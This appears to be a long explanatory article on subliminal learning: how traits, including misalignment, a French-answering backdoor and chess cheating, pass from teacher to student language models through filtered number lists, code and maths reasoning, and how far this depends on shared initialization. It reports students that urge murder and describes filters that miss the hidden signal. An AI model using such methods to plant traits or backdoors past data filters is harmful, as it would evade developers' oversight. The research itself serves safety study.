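# Which real training pipelines meet the shared-initialization condition for hidden trait transmission

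## How a model can pass on traits through unrelated data

Hidden trait transmission occurs when a language model acquires a behavioural tendency of another model from training data unrelated to that tendency. In the standard example, researchers instruct one model to favour owls, have it write lists of numbers, and train a second model on those lists. The second model then answers "owl" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025) and called it by that name. Their peer-reviewed account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

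The teacher is the model that produces the training signal, and the student is the model that trains on it. A trait is any behavioural tendency that might pass between them, from a harmless one such as a favourite animal to misalignment, which in these experiments means giving answers that, for example, call for crime or violence. Developers often train one model on another's output and rely on filters to remove what they do not want. If a trait can pass through text unrelated to it, a developer could delete every objectionable sentence and the student could still acquire the teacher's faults.

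### How developers train a model, and train one model on another

Given a piece of text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a short number). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the many numerical values that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge and varied body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any task.

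Developers then refine the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones and penalises the bad. For a mathematics problem, the score may depend only on whether the final answer is right. At any point, developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and start one or more new training runs from it. The weights from which a run starts are its initialization. A fine-tuned model's initialization is therefore an existing checkpoint, whereas pretraining usually starts from random numbers.

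Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Song and Zheng (2026) compare its main forms in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. These forms differ in what the student receives from the teacher and in where the training text comes from.

In hard-label distillation, the developer samples text from the teacher and fine-tunes the student to predict that text. If the teacher continues the list "285, 574, 384" with "720", training raises the student's probability for "720" at that position. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so the method works even through a commercial interface that returns nothing else.

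Logit distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for all the candidate tokens. If the teacher gives "720" a probability of 5% and "719" a probability of 3%, training moves the student's probabilities towards those figures. At each position, training minimises −Σ *q(a)* log *p(a)* over the vocabulary, where *q(a)* is the teacher's probability of token *a* and *p(a)* is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two distributions match.

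In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. If the student continues the list with "385" and the teacher gives "385" a lower probability than the student did, the update makes "385" less likely. In a common version, the update for each token is weighted by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is positive when the teacher's probability is higher and negative when it is lower. The method is in commercial use. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers adopted it.

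The language-model experiments of Cloud and colleagues all use hard-label distillation, the form in which the student sees least of the teacher.

### The experiment with numbers

Cloud and colleagues start with a reference model, which in the main version is OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. They turn it into a teacher with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question. The prompt for a teacher that loves owls begins, "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." In other versions, they fine-tune the teacher to have the trait. They then ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and collect 30,000 completions. A filter removes every completion that departs from a strict format of digits, spaces and basic punctuation, which is between 23% and 38% of them. They randomly select 10,000 of the remaining completions so that every teacher's dataset is the same size.

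The student is a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano without the owl instruction. Cloud and colleagues fine-tune it on the 10,000 examples for 10 epochs (passes through the data), using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not publish the details of that service, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) points out, so nobody outside the company knows exactly what kind of update produced the best-known results.

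Cloud and colleagues tested the student by asking it 50 variants of one question, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", and sampling 200 answers to each. GPT-4.1 nano answered "owl" 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time after training on the owl teacher's numbers. They ran the procedure for five animals and five trees, and all ten students named their teacher's choice more often after training.

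Two controls show that the shift depends on the particular teacher. Students trained on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano generated without a system prompt show no comparable change, so training on number lists alone does not cause the shift. When the numbers come from a teacher with a different favourite animal, the student's rate of choosing the target animal, such as owls, stays flat or, often, falls.

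The result also held when the researchers made the teacher by fine-tuning instead of with a system prompt, and for 15 more animals they had picked before seeing any outcome. It was weaker, with some exceptions, when they looked for the animal in short stories or multiple-choice answers. General ability fell slightly, with the student trained on eagle numbers losing four percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

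The owl figure is not typical of the effect's size, however. In the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for a few animals, such as cats, penguins and phoenixes, transferred strongly, but most animals showed weak or negative results. In Gemma 3 4B, students named the target animal 31% more often on average, in relative terms, while students trained on ordinary numbers named it 8% less often. Cloud and colleagues do not know why preferences for some animals fail to transfer.

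The second number experiment replaces a trivial trait, a favourite animal, with misalignment. Betley and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code begins to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which is larger than GPT-4.1 nano, in the same way to make a misaligned teacher. For comparison, they trained one teacher on secure code and another on the same insecure code with requests that said it was for teaching. Neither became misaligned. All three teachers wrote number lists. Besides applying the format filter, the researchers banned 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, including 666, 911 and 187 (the California penal code section on murder).

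They then gave each student eight neutral prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", and had another language model rate the answers. It rated almost 10% of the answers from the misaligned teacher's student as misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the control students and 0% for the original GPT-4.1. The researchers had added a line to each prompt asking for a list of single words, so that it resembled the training data. They report that this enlarged the effect, so the rate would presumably be lower in ordinary conversation. The misaligned teacher's student also made 2% more false statements on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

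### Code and reasoning traces

Because few people train models on number lists, Cloud and colleagues repeated the work with material closer to practice. For the animals and trees, they had the teachers complete short Python programs, telling them to avoid comments and unusual variable names. Code can contain ordinary words, so it needed a stricter filter. They first removed every program containing the target word, which was between 2.5% and 5.4% of each teacher's output. They then had GPT-4.1 check the rest for references to the animal, "however subtle", and it rejected less than 1%. Students trained on the 10,814 programs that remained for each teacher again shifted towards that teacher's favourite.

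The other new material was chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. The misaligned teacher and its controls solved each grade-school mathematics problem three times. Cloud and colleagues discarded every solution with a wrong answer, and every solution whose alignment score from GPT-4.1 fell below a deliberately high threshold. These filters removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 23% and 12% for the two controls. The remaining solutions look ordinary. In one of the lowest-scoring solutions to pass, the teacher correctly works out how far a night guard walks around a warehouse if he skips two of his ten rounds.

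Students trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of the neutral questions, compared with fewer than 1% for students of the control teachers. Some of the answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity. The researchers again matched the test questions to the training format, which again increased the measured effect. This experiment is the closest of them all to industrial practice, where developers routinely keep a model's correct solutions and train on them.

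### Whether the filters missed something

The obvious objection is that the data did mention the trait, but too faintly for the filters to detect. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as a mention. Cloud and colleagues call a text semantically related to a trait if it refers to the trait or is associated with it, and unrelated otherwise. For example, "the country where Paris is located" refers to France, and the number 33 is associated with France because it is the country's telephone code. They acknowledge that the definition has no precise boundary.

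The researchers give several reasons to think that their data meet this standard. The number lists use only 16 different characters, none of them a letter, which leaves little room to express "owl". This is a strong point, but it doesn't apply to code or mathematics, where the case rests more on attempts to detect the trait. The researchers read through samples and asked language models to identify the trait from the data, which the models could not reliably do. They also placed the training examples, up to the entire dataset, in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, and its favourite animal did not change. If the lists contained a hint that the model could read, it would probably have had some influence there.

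None of this is proof. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could barely distinguish the misaligned teacher's solutions from an aligned teacher's, but this could mean either that the solutions were clean or that the judge was poor. Cloud and colleagues also argue that any meaning in the data should affect unrelated models too, yet transfer between them mostly fails, and they give a theorem in which the content of the data does not matter. The first argument is now weaker, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did transfer between models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

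*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports a later test on Pythia-160M, a small open research model. The researchers replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw, weighted by how often each number came first in the teacher's completions. The students still showed between 40% and 92% of the original transfer. In that model, at least, much of the signal is simply how often the teacher picks each number. GPT-4.1 nano seems to differ. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so order must matter there as well.

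Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They generated uniformly random numbers, estimated which ones would push a model towards or away from a chosen animal, and excluded some from training on that basis. This changed the model's stated favourite animal. The numbers that were useful varied from model to model, and even between training runs that differed only in their random seed. The note is preliminary, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the numbers have a hidden meaning any reader could in principle discover. The link between a number and an animal appears to lie in the particular model's weights.

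The evidence is weaker for natural language. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (2026) describes training on faithful paraphrases that two automated judges and a keyword filter had checked for traces of the trait. Transfer was strong for two of the five traits, weak for two and absent for one, and the researchers could not rule out slight differences in meaning. Leakage is very unlikely to explain the number results, but it is a more likely explanation when the data contain sentences.

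### The limits of the experiments, and the starting point they share

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are simple and unlike the ways developers use advanced models. They leave open which traits can pass in this way, under what conditions, and whether further training on harmless data would undo the change. According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the paper, they also acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits.

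*Beyond Owls* (2026) has since extended that last limit, reporting that two other traits passed through number lists alone. One was a backdoor that made Qwen3.5-9B tend to answer in French after a female name, and the other was cheating in a chess game, in Qwen3.6-27B. Both required more data or more information from the teacher than the owl preference did. The backdoor needed either 4.5 million number lists or 90,000 lists plus the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. The chess result also relied on such probabilities.

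In the experiments that produced the owl, code and mathematics results, the student starts from the same model that the researchers used to make the teacher. If they made the teacher with a system prompt, the two have identical weights until the student's training begins. If they made it by fine-tuning, the two differ only by that fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues observe that companies train models on the outputs of earlier versions, larger models, specialised models and competitors' models. In some of these cases the student descends from the same weights as its teacher, as in the owl experiment, and in others it does not.

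## What it means for two models to share an initialization

The owl student and its teacher meet the shared-initialization condition because both start from the same weights. In the small image classifiers described below, the shared weights are random numbers rather than a pretrained checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues offer evidence that the condition matters, through a theorem that relies on it and experiments where the teacher and student start from different weights.

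### Why one step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher

The theorem concerns two copies of one network, a teacher and a student. The teacher's weights change by a small amount *ε*Δ, where Δ is the direction of the change and *ε* sets its size. The student then takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the gap between its outputs and the teacher's, on any inputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, shifts each weight in proportion to how much the shift would reduce that gap.

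Cloud and colleagues prove that, if *ε* is small enough, the student's step has a non-negative inner product with the teacher's. You get the inner product by multiplying the two steps' changes to each weight and adding up the results. A non-negative result means the steps are at most 90 degrees apart, so the student moves either partly in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it.

The reason is easiest to see in a network with a single output *f*, trained on half the squared error. Let *g(x)* be the gradient of *f* with respect to the weights, which lists how much the output on input *x* changes as each weight changes.

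1. The teacher's change is small, so its output on *x* now differs from the student's by about *ε*(*g(x)*·Δ).
2. Gradient descent moves the student by that gap times *g(x)*, times a learning rate *η* that sets the size of the step. The student's step is *ηε*(*g(x)*·Δ)*g(x)*.
3. The inner product of this step with Δ is *ηε*(*g(x)*·Δ)².

A square is never negative, so an average of squares over many inputs isn't either. The argument uses the shared start twice. First, the two copies agreed before the teacher changed, so the gap between them comes entirely from that change. Second, they have the same weights, so the same *g(x)* appears in both factors of the multiplication and the product is a square.

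A language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary and usually trains on cross-entropy, the loss given earlier for logit distillation. The inner product is then proportional to a variance instead of a square, so it still cannot be negative. This is the variance, across tokens, of how much the teacher's change raises each token's score, weighted by the model's own probabilities.

Suppose the teacher's change came from gradient descent on some loss, such as one that falls as the model outputs "owl" more often. The theorem shows that the student's imitation step then lowers that loss too, even if the student trains only on numbers. The exception is when the inner product is exactly zero, which could happen if the weights behind the trait had no influence on the outputs that the student imitates. Cloud and colleagues expect this only if someone engineers it.

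### A worked example with two weights

A teacher and a student both start as the network *f(x)* = *w*·*x*, with its two weights at (0, 0). Trait training moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, 0.2). The student then imitates the teacher on the single input *x* = (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 0.3 and the student outputs 0. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so the student's step is *η* × 0.3 × (1, 1). The inner product of this step with the teacher's is *η*(0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2), or +0.09*η*.

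The teacher changed the second weight twice as much as the first, but the student changed both equally because it could learn only the sum of the teacher's weights from one input. The student still moved each weight in the same direction as the teacher did.

If the student instead starts at (0.5, 0) and imitates the same teacher on the same input, its output is 0.5, which is 0.2 too high, so its step is *η* × −0.2 × (1, 1). The inner product is −0.06*η*, so the student moves against the direction of the trait. The imitation still works, since the student's output on (1, 1) falls from 0.5 towards 0.3, but the student is mostly correcting a difference that existed before the teacher had any trait.

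Cloud and colleagues make the same point about networks in general. When the starting weights differ, the largest part of the student's update is the one it would have made if the teacher had never acquired the trait. In the example, a teacher still at (0, 0) would have given an inner product of −0.15*η*. The trait raised this to −0.06*η*, a change of +0.09*η*, the same as with the shared start. The signal is still present, but an experimenter could see it only by comparing the student with a control student whose teacher lacks the trait.

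That result depends on the network being linear. In a deep network the gradient depends on the current weights, so two models with different weights have different gradients on the same input. The square in the proof then becomes a product of two different numbers, and that product can be positive or negative. The theorem shows that a shared initialization is sufficient for transfer under its assumptions. It gives no reason to expect transfer between models that start with different weights, but it does not rule it out.

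### What the theorem does not cover

Even when the two models share an initialization, the theorem establishes only the direction in which the trait loss changes, and the loss could fall by too little to change a single answer. The proof also covers only the student's first training step, because after that step the student no longer has the shared initial weights. And if trait training has moved the teacher far from those weights, the approximation in the first line of the derivation fails.

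Real experiments differ from the theorem's setup in most of these ways. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their language-model students take many training steps and learn from filtered, sampled text rather than full probabilities. The effect seems to occur anyway, but they leave open exactly what conditions it requires. The best-known version of the experiment differs further because the teacher's preference for owls comes from a system prompt, which doesn't change its weights. The theorem therefore applies only if the prompt acts much as a small change of weights would.

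How much the shared start matters in practice is therefore a question for experiments.

### Number lists passed between different language models

Cloud and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with teachers and students based on different models. In one version they tried every pairing of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o. In the other they paired GPT-4.1 nano with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Some preferences fail to transfer even between copies of one model. To avoid mistaking such failures for an effect of the pairing, the researchers tested only animal preferences that both models in a pair could transfer to their own copies.

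Students reliably picked up the preference from a teacher of their own type, but not from a teacher of another type in either version of the experiment. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which each increased the other's preference for the target animal.

Cloud and colleagues explain the exception by citing a May 2025 podcast interview with Michelle Pokrass, who led OpenAI's work on GPT-4.1. They take it to mean that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share an initialization, while GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not. According to a summary of the interview on TubeGraph, the standard GPT-4.1 received a "mid-train" or freshness update, whereas mini and nano were new pretraining runs. This kind of update is further training of an existing pretrained model. Pokrass does not appear to have named that model. It is probably GPT-4o's base, but this is not documented.

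If the account is right, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have a common ancestor, but further pretraining and separate fine-tuning have since made their weights differ by an amount OpenAI has not disclosed. The exception would then be more informative than transfer between identical models, because it would show that transfer can happen even after the weights have diverged.

The negative results are less conclusive. Each pairing of OpenAI models had five training runs, each with a different animal, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. Later work, including *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with separate weights. The comparison between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B also doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the models differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer too. Researchers used a much smaller network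 to vary the starting weights alone.

### The digit classifier

Cloud and colleagues built a small network to classify MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units, ten outputs for the ten digits, and some extra outputs that stand for nothing. One copy of the network, the teacher, learns to recognise digits by training on the ten digit outputs alone. A second copy, the student, starts with the same random weights as the teacher. It trains only on images of random noise, and only to match the teacher's extra outputs.

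The student learns to classify digits without ever seeing a digit or a label. With three extra outputs, its accuracy exceeds 50%, compared with about 10% for guessing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also notes this result. When Cloud and colleagues used more extra outputs, the student nearly matched the teacher's accuracy.

This happens because the same hidden layers feed both sets of outputs. When the student learns to match the extra outputs, its hidden layers shift towards the teacher's. Its digit outputs are untrained, but they can still use the shifted layers because they began as copies of the teacher's. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this on a network with one hidden layer. The ordinary student reached 75.16% accuracy. When they froze the output layers and trained only the hidden layer, accuracy was still 73.11%. When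 they froze the hidden layer, it was 8.37%, the same as with no training.

Hidden trait transmission disappears when the student starts from different random weights than the teacher. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer to such students, and Li and colleagues measured 9.52%. In these experiments, the teacher and student have the same architecture, data and training method, so only the starting weights can explain the difference.

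### Students that match the teacher only in part

Cloud and colleagues then asked whether a student could make up for different starting weights by imitating the teacher. Before the teacher learned any digits, they trained the student to reproduce the untrained teacher's outputs. This made the student behaviourally matched, meaning that it responded much as the teacher did despite having different weights. They then ran the usual experiment. Some transfer returned, even when the student differed from the teacher in number of layers, width or activation function. Accuracy rose with longer matching until it levelled off at about 37%, and it was lower when the matching used digit images instead of noise. They say the plateau probably reflects the use of only three extra outputs.

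The paper describes the matching as covering only the extra outputs, which is hard to reconcile with this result. If the student's digit outputs started at their own random values and were never trained, nothing would determine which output stands for which digit, and accuracy would average 10% however well the hidden layers matched. Presumably the matching also covered the digit outputs, or the student kept the teacher's.

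*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) supports this reasoning. The researchers gave the student the teacher's starting weights but replaced one part at a time with new random values, averaging over 20 runs. Replacing one or both hidden layers weakened the transfer, but enough extra outputs restored it. Replacing the layer that produces the extra outputs strongly suppressed transfer, and replacing the layer that produces the digit outputs left the student at chance in every case. The researchers also obtained transfer from the standard network to a convolutional one, a different kind of image model, as long as the two shared both output layers.

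In the classifier, teacher and student need to share the initialization of the layers that turn hidden features into outputs, but the rest of the network can differ. The earlier failures came from students whose weights were all new, including those in the output layers. It is unclear how far the classifier result applies to language models. Brockers and colleagues point out that a language model uses one output layer for everything, so an experimenter cannot separate the outputs related to a trait from the others.

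The classifier experiments isolate the starting weights most cleanly, but they may also involve a somewhat different mechanism from the owl experiment. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes transfer in language models to a fixed shift in the model's internal activations. If the same were true of the classifier, a student should be able to learn by adjusting only its biases, the constants that each layer adds to its result. When the researchers trained only the biases, accuracy stayed near 10%. They limit their explanation to language models and leave the classifier to future work.

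### From one step to many

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, also used the classifier to test whether the theorem's result persists beyond the first step. They trained 100 students with the same initialization as their teachers and three extra outputs. Accuracy averaged 55.28% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs. At each step, they compared the student's imitation update with the update that would have improved its recognition of digits.

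The imitation update and the update that would improve digit recognition agreed in direction on about 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. To test whether so slight an agreement could matter, Kitkana and Arora subtracted the part of each imitation update that would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student learned to match the extra outputs as well as before.

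This is good evidence that the weak agreement causes the transfer. However, the intervention removes the helpful part of an update and leaves any harmful part in place, so it also pushes the student away from recognising digits, and the loss on digits rose markedly. In another test, a proposed defence held the student close to its original outputs early in training. This weakened the agreement during the first epoch, but final accuracy was still 48.97%. Transfer therefore does not depend only on the opening steps, where the theorem fits best.

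Li and colleagues explain the persistence theoretically. They split the change in the student's prediction on an image into three parts. The first comes from the teacher's own training on that image and has the form of a square, as in the one-step proof. The second comes from the drift of the weights during training, and the third from the teacher's training on other images. They argue that the last two average out over many steps while the first accumulates. They assume this averaging rather than prove it, but it fits their observations and those of Kitkana and Arora.

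### Seven degrees of relatedness

In real pipelines, the teacher and student models are often related but not identical. The student may have had its own fine-tuning, or it may be a cut-down copy of the teacher. The scale below runs roughly from the closest relationship to the most distant.

| Degree | What it means | Whether the theorem covers it | Results from the experiments above |
|---|---|---|---|
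| 1. Identical starting weights | The student starts from the same checkpoint as the teacher | Yes, for one small step by each | Transfer in the GPT models, Qwen2.5-7B and the digit classifier |
| 2. Different fine-tunes of one base | Each model has had its own fine-tuning before the student begins to imitate | In part, if the weights are still very close | No test of this case alone |
| 3. Further pretraining | One model descends from the other through more pretraining | In part, if the weights are still very close | Transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, if the account of their lineage is right |
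| 4. Partly inherited weights | The student keeps some of the teacher's weights, and the rest are new or missing | No | Transfer in the classifier when the output layers match |
| 5. Behaviourally matched | The weights differ, but one model has learned to imitate the other closely | No | Partial transfer in the classifier, up to about 37% accuracy |
| 6. Same recipe, separate weights | Both models had the same architecture and training method, but in separate runs | No | No transfer in the classifier |
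| 7. Unrelated families | The models differ in architecture, training data and usually developer | No | No reliable transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B |

The proof only partly covers models that differ through separate fine-tunes or further pretraining. Its first half allows any small change to the teacher, whatever caused it, so one can treat the student's current weights as the shared start and the whole difference between the two models as the teacher's change. If that difference is small, the student moves towards the teacher overall. But the trait is only one component of the difference, and the student may move away from the teacher on that component. This happened to the student at (0.5, 0), whose step had an inner product of +0.04*η* with the direction from its own weights to the teacher's and −0.06*η* with the direction of the trait.

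Some pairs are hard to place. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.1 mini and nano separately from GPT-4.1 and has not published how closely the recipes match, so they belong in the sixth or seventh row. Two models that start pretraining from the same random weights but see their data in a different order go in the sixth row, because a full pretraining run separates them, though they are closer than most pairs there. A student can also fit two rows. If a developer removes layers from a model and trains the rest to imitate the original, the result has partly inherited weights and is also behaviourally matched.

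For language models, Cloud and colleagues tested only the two ends of the scale and one other pair, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They state in the summary of their *Nature* paper that transfer occurs when base models are the same or behaviourally matched, but the evidence for matching comes from the digit classifier. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* has since covered part of the range between the two ends, with teachers and students from different points in one pretraining run and from separate runs of the same recipe.

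## Whether shared weights are necessary or only make transfer stronger

If trait transfer requires teacher and student to share their starting weights, one reliable case of transfer through unrelated data between models with different starting weights would refute the condition. Cloud and colleagues' failed attempts at such transfer were too few to settle the question. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo looked for counterexamples across tens of thousands of training runs. They found transfer in every kind of pair they tried, including pairs with different architectures, but it was usually much weaker than transfer between copies of one model.

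### Separating the things two models can share

To find out which shared property matters, Tang and colleagues used families of small open models whose developers had repeated pretraining under different conditions. The Pythia models have 160 million weights and differ in random starting weights, data order, or both. The OLMo models have about a billion weights and differ in random starting weights, pretraining corpus, or both.

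In these comparisons, "initialization" means the random weights before pretraining, whereas the shared-initialization condition strictly requires a teacher and student made from the same finished model. Two Pythia models with the same random start but a different data order therefore don't meet it.

Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia variants labeled as having different random starting weights actually have the same ones. They therefore retrained two models with different starting weights, and a copy of the original for comparison.

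The procedure follows the owl experiment, adapted for base models, which complete text instead of answering questions. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on 50 sentence openings such as "My favorite animal is the", each completed with the target animal. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of the lists that passed a format filter. The researchers measured the preference as the average probability, over 50 new openings, that the student gives the animal as the next word. Each student has a matched control, trained the same way on lists from a model without the preference. The gain is the student's probability minus the control's, in percentage points.

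### Counting the students that beat every control

The average gain could hide transfer that occurs in only a minority of runs, so Tang and colleagues count exceedances. A run is an exceedance if its student gives the target animal a higher probability than any control student does. To find out how few exceedances would occur by chance, the researchers ran permutation tests. They randomly reassigned the results between treated and control students 20,000 times and counted the exceedances each time.

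For Pythia pairs that differ in both random starting weights and data order, the real count was 5,010 exceedances, while 95% of the random reassignments gave no more than 586.

| Models | What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
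| Pythia-160M | Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia-160M | Data order, but not random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia-160M | Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo-1B | Everything (same model) | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo-1B | Random starting weights, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo-1B | Corpus, but not random starting weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
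| OLMo-1B | Neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | Family, but not size | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | Similar tokenizers, but not architecture | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

In every row, the count is far above the chance rate, which is roughly 2% to 6% of runs by the same tests. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M cannot have the same weights because they differ in number of layers and in width, but preferences still passed between them in both directions. Shared initialization is therefore not strictly necessary for transfer between these models.

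The medians cover only the runs that beat every control, so they understate the gap between the rows. In about half of the same-model Pythia runs, the student beat every control and gained more than 35 points. When the models shared neither random starting weights nor data order, only about one run in ten beat every control and gained 0.8 points or more. Before any fine-tuning, the 160M models give the animals in question probabilities between 0.11% and 1.24%, so a gain of 0.8 points is real but would hardly be noticeable in a conversation.

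### Whether the random starting weights matter on their own

In Pythia, sharing a random initialization seems to help transfer. Pairs that share the initialization but not the data order beat every control in 47% of runs, compared with 19% for pairs that share neither, and their median gain is several times larger. Sharing the data order gives no such advantage.

The OLMo results do not show this pattern. Pairs that share only a random initialization show no more transfer than pairs that share neither the initialization nor the corpus, and somewhat less than pairs that share only the corpus. One possible reason is that the Pythia pairs with a shared initialization trained on the same text in a different order, whereas these OLMo pairs trained on different corpora, which may erase more of the effect of the shared initialization. This is a guess, and the permutation tests cannot confirm it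 because they check for transfer within a row, not for differences between rows.

In both families, transfer drops sharply once teacher and student are no longer the same finished model. Further differences seem to matter little. Transfer between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, which have different architectures and training data, is about as strong as transfer between two Pythia models from separate runs of one recipe. If transfer increased steadily with relatedness, one would expect it to be clearly stronger between the two Pythia models.

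Transfer also varies widely between pairs around these averages. The largest gain between Pythia models that share neither random start nor data order was 61.1 points, more than most same-model students gained. That was the best of about 26,000 runs, so it is not a typical result, but it shows that transfer between models with different weights can be large. Swapping the roles of teacher and student can also change the amount of transfer substantially, even between models of the same size and architecture. Tang and colleagues suggest that some models are better at passing on a preference and others at picking one up, and they saw the same difference between checkpoints of a single pretraining run. A model that transfers poorly to its own copies could therefore still affect another model.

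### How far small base models can be a guide

These figures may not hold for commercial systems. Most of the detailed experiments use models with 160 million weights and no instruction training. The traits are preferences, mostly for animals and less often for trees or colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long student training, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Tang and colleagues detected transfer after much shorter training, but they caution that its size may differ in practical distillation.

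The teachers could also get worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers accepted a teacher if its loss on such text had risen by no more than 3 nats, which allows up to a twentyfold increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. That is a limit, not a typical value, but no developer would release a model near it.

The damage to the students cannot explain all of the cross-model transfer, because the same training barely affected language modelling in OLMo-1B, and preferences still passed between different OLMo models. In Pythia, much of the signal lies in how often the teacher picks each number, a crude signal that a different model might easily pick up. In OLMo, keeping only those frequencies preserved just 5% to 36% of the same-model transfer. Preferences can therefore pass between different models even when number frequencies carry less of the signal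 than they do in Pythia.

### Larger models from different companies

A test with bigger, instruction-trained models gave much the same result. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) instructed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to love cats and had it write one million number lists, a hundred times as many as each owl student saw. They fine-tuned two students on the same lists, one from Qwen2.5-7B itself and one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the fine-tuning settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

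Each setting had only one training run, but smaller runs on 200,000 lists, two per student, showed the same gap. Because the comparison is with Llama before any training, it can't show whether a million neutral lists from Qwen would also have moved the answers slightly. The result still agrees with earlier work. Feng and colleagues note that Schrodi and colleagues saw some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models, though Tang and colleagues describe those cases as few and modest. Filtered natural-language text has also carried preferences across model families, though it can retain faint traces of the preference that a careful reader might detect.

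In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tried to pass on a skill, counting how often a letter occurs in a string of words. They fine-tuned a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher until it counted correctly 97.6% of the time, then had it answer 11,000 everyday instructions. They removed prompts and answers containing words related to counting or spelling. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on the remaining answers. When they fine-tuned only the attention layers of both models, the student reached 59.8%. A control student trained on the original Qwen's answers scored 26.6%.

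When the student was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, the training had no clear effect. The student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Nemotron can learn the task, since direct training on counting examples raised its score to 80.9%.

This result is weaker evidence for a strict shared-weights requirement than it seems. The correct answers in the test are spread evenly over the numbers 0 to 10, so a model that always gave the same number would score 9.1%. Nemotron therefore started at about the level of guessing, whereas Qwen already had some skill for the training to strengthen. The same researchers also tried to teach a skill that the student lacked entirely, predicting the outputs of a small random network. When trained on sampled text, even a student with the same base as the teacher learned only the format of the answers. Nemotron may have failed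 because it had a different base, because it had no skill to build on, or for both reasons. Its result also isn't directly comparable with the animal-preference results, because the carrier was ordinary prose and the trait was an ability.

The failures that Cloud and colleagues reported are also compatible with weak transfer between models, since their few runs per pair could easily have missed an effect of a point or two. A test that relies on direct questions can also miss most of the transfer. Feng and colleagues found that many of their student models answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mention the target animal in replies to everyday questions.

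### The first explanation: compatible output layers

According to Brockers and colleagues, the weights that need to be shared are those in the output layers. In their digit classifier, a student with new random hidden layers can still learn from the teacher if the layers producing the extra outputs and the digit outputs match the teacher's.

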